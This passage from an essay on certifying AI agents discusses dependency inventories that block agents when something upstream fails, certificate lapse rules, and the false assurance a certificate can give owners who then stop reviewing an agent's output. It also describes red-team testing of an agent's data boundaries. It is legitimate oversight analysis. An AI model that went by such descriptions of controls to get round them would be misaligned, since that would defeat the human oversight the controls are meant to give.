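Who must reassess is a separate question from who caused the failure. The tax service changed its system, and the firm's certificate may have depended on the old one. Narayanan and Nagaraj (2026) argue in *Recursive Governance* that the usual inventory of approved models can't handle such dependencies. Banks' inventories list each model's purpose, inputs, outputs and validation status, and people update them periodically. For an agent, all of these can change between reviews, and a supplier can change the underlying model without telling the bank.

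Narayanan and Nagaraj propose an inventory that records which agents depend on which and stops any agent without a valid entry from running. If an agent fails a test, drifts too far or gets a new underlying model, the inventory changes its status immediately. A failed test also blocks every agent that depends on the failed one. In their simulation of 17 agents, one failure blocked the six agents downstream and left the other ten running. This result follows from their blocking rule, so the simulation shows that the software works as intended. It doesn't show that the six agents were unsafe or that the ten were safe.

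The inventory's lapse rule is useful because an agent loses its approval when something it depends on fails, without waiting for the next audit. But the inventory relies on agents' declared dependencies, so a skill that the accounts agent installs while running would be missing until the agent's configuration file listed it. The inventory also assumes that one organisation can block every agent on the list. The firm can stop its own agent from using the tax service, but it won't know that the service has a new model unless the service discloses it.

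Extending the lapse rule to outside partners would make certificates expire very quickly. If the accounts agent dealt with 12 other agents and each changed once a month, there would be 144 changes a year, and a certificate that lapsed at every change would last two and a half days on average. A contract could reduce the burden by requiring partners to give notice only of certain changes, such as a new model or subcontractor, and by stating who pays for the retest. Such a contract is feasible with a tax service that has a few thousand clients but not with strangers on the open web, so the firm's certificate would have to cover only its own system.

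### False assurance or useful evidence?

People who oppose certifying open systems can argue that buyers may check a system less once it is certified. Suppose the accounts agent sends 200 messages a week and 2% contain a serious mistake. The owner reads them all and catches three of the four mistakes, so one gets out. The vendor then halves the agent's error rate to earn a certificate. If the owner trusts the certificate and stops reading, two mistakes get out each week, twice as many as before the agent improved.

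The error in this example can occur even if the certifier is honest. The owner has used a true statement about a tested version to answer a different question, and the word "certified" encourages that. The gap between what was tested and what the owner wants to know is wider for a system with unknown counterparties, because the certifier hasn't seen most of what will determine the outcome. Vendors may also prefer whichever certificate is easiest to obtain, and buyers who can't compare what the certificates cover will struggle to notice.

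Most agents in the AI Agent Index had no published third-party test data, and buyers will deploy agents anyway on the strength of a sales presentation. The case for certificates is that requiring vendors to define a fixed scope, submit to outside tests and keep logs would give buyers better evidence, even if the certificate covered only part of the risk. Zeltser takes roughly this view of AIUC-1, treating the report as useful evidence that someone tested agent-specific controls, and expects any new certification to need several cycles of scrutiny before it becomes credible.

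The objection is stronger against a certificate for "the agent" or "the system" than against one for a limit that separate software enforces. In the example, the owner stopped reading messages because the certificate seemed to cover their content. A certificate for the mail server would have given the owner no reason to stop, provided the owner understood its scope. Having the certificate expire when the tools change helps for a similar reason, because it reminds the owner that the evidence was about the agent with its earlier tools. Whether small firms would heed this reminder is an empirical question, and software that blocked the agent until somebody renewed the certificate would be safer than a notice.

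A certificate of this kind for the accounts agent could fit in a paragraph. It would name the mail server's version and the agent's permissions and tools. It would state that a skilled tester with full control of those tools spent, say, three days trying to reach an address outside the approved list and failed. It would expire after 90 days, or immediately if any named item changed. It would also state that it does not cover the content of messages to approved suppliers or what other companies' agents do. The tax service could obtain a matching certificate for its own boundary. Together the two would show where data can go between the firms, but neither would cover whether the figures in the tax return are right.
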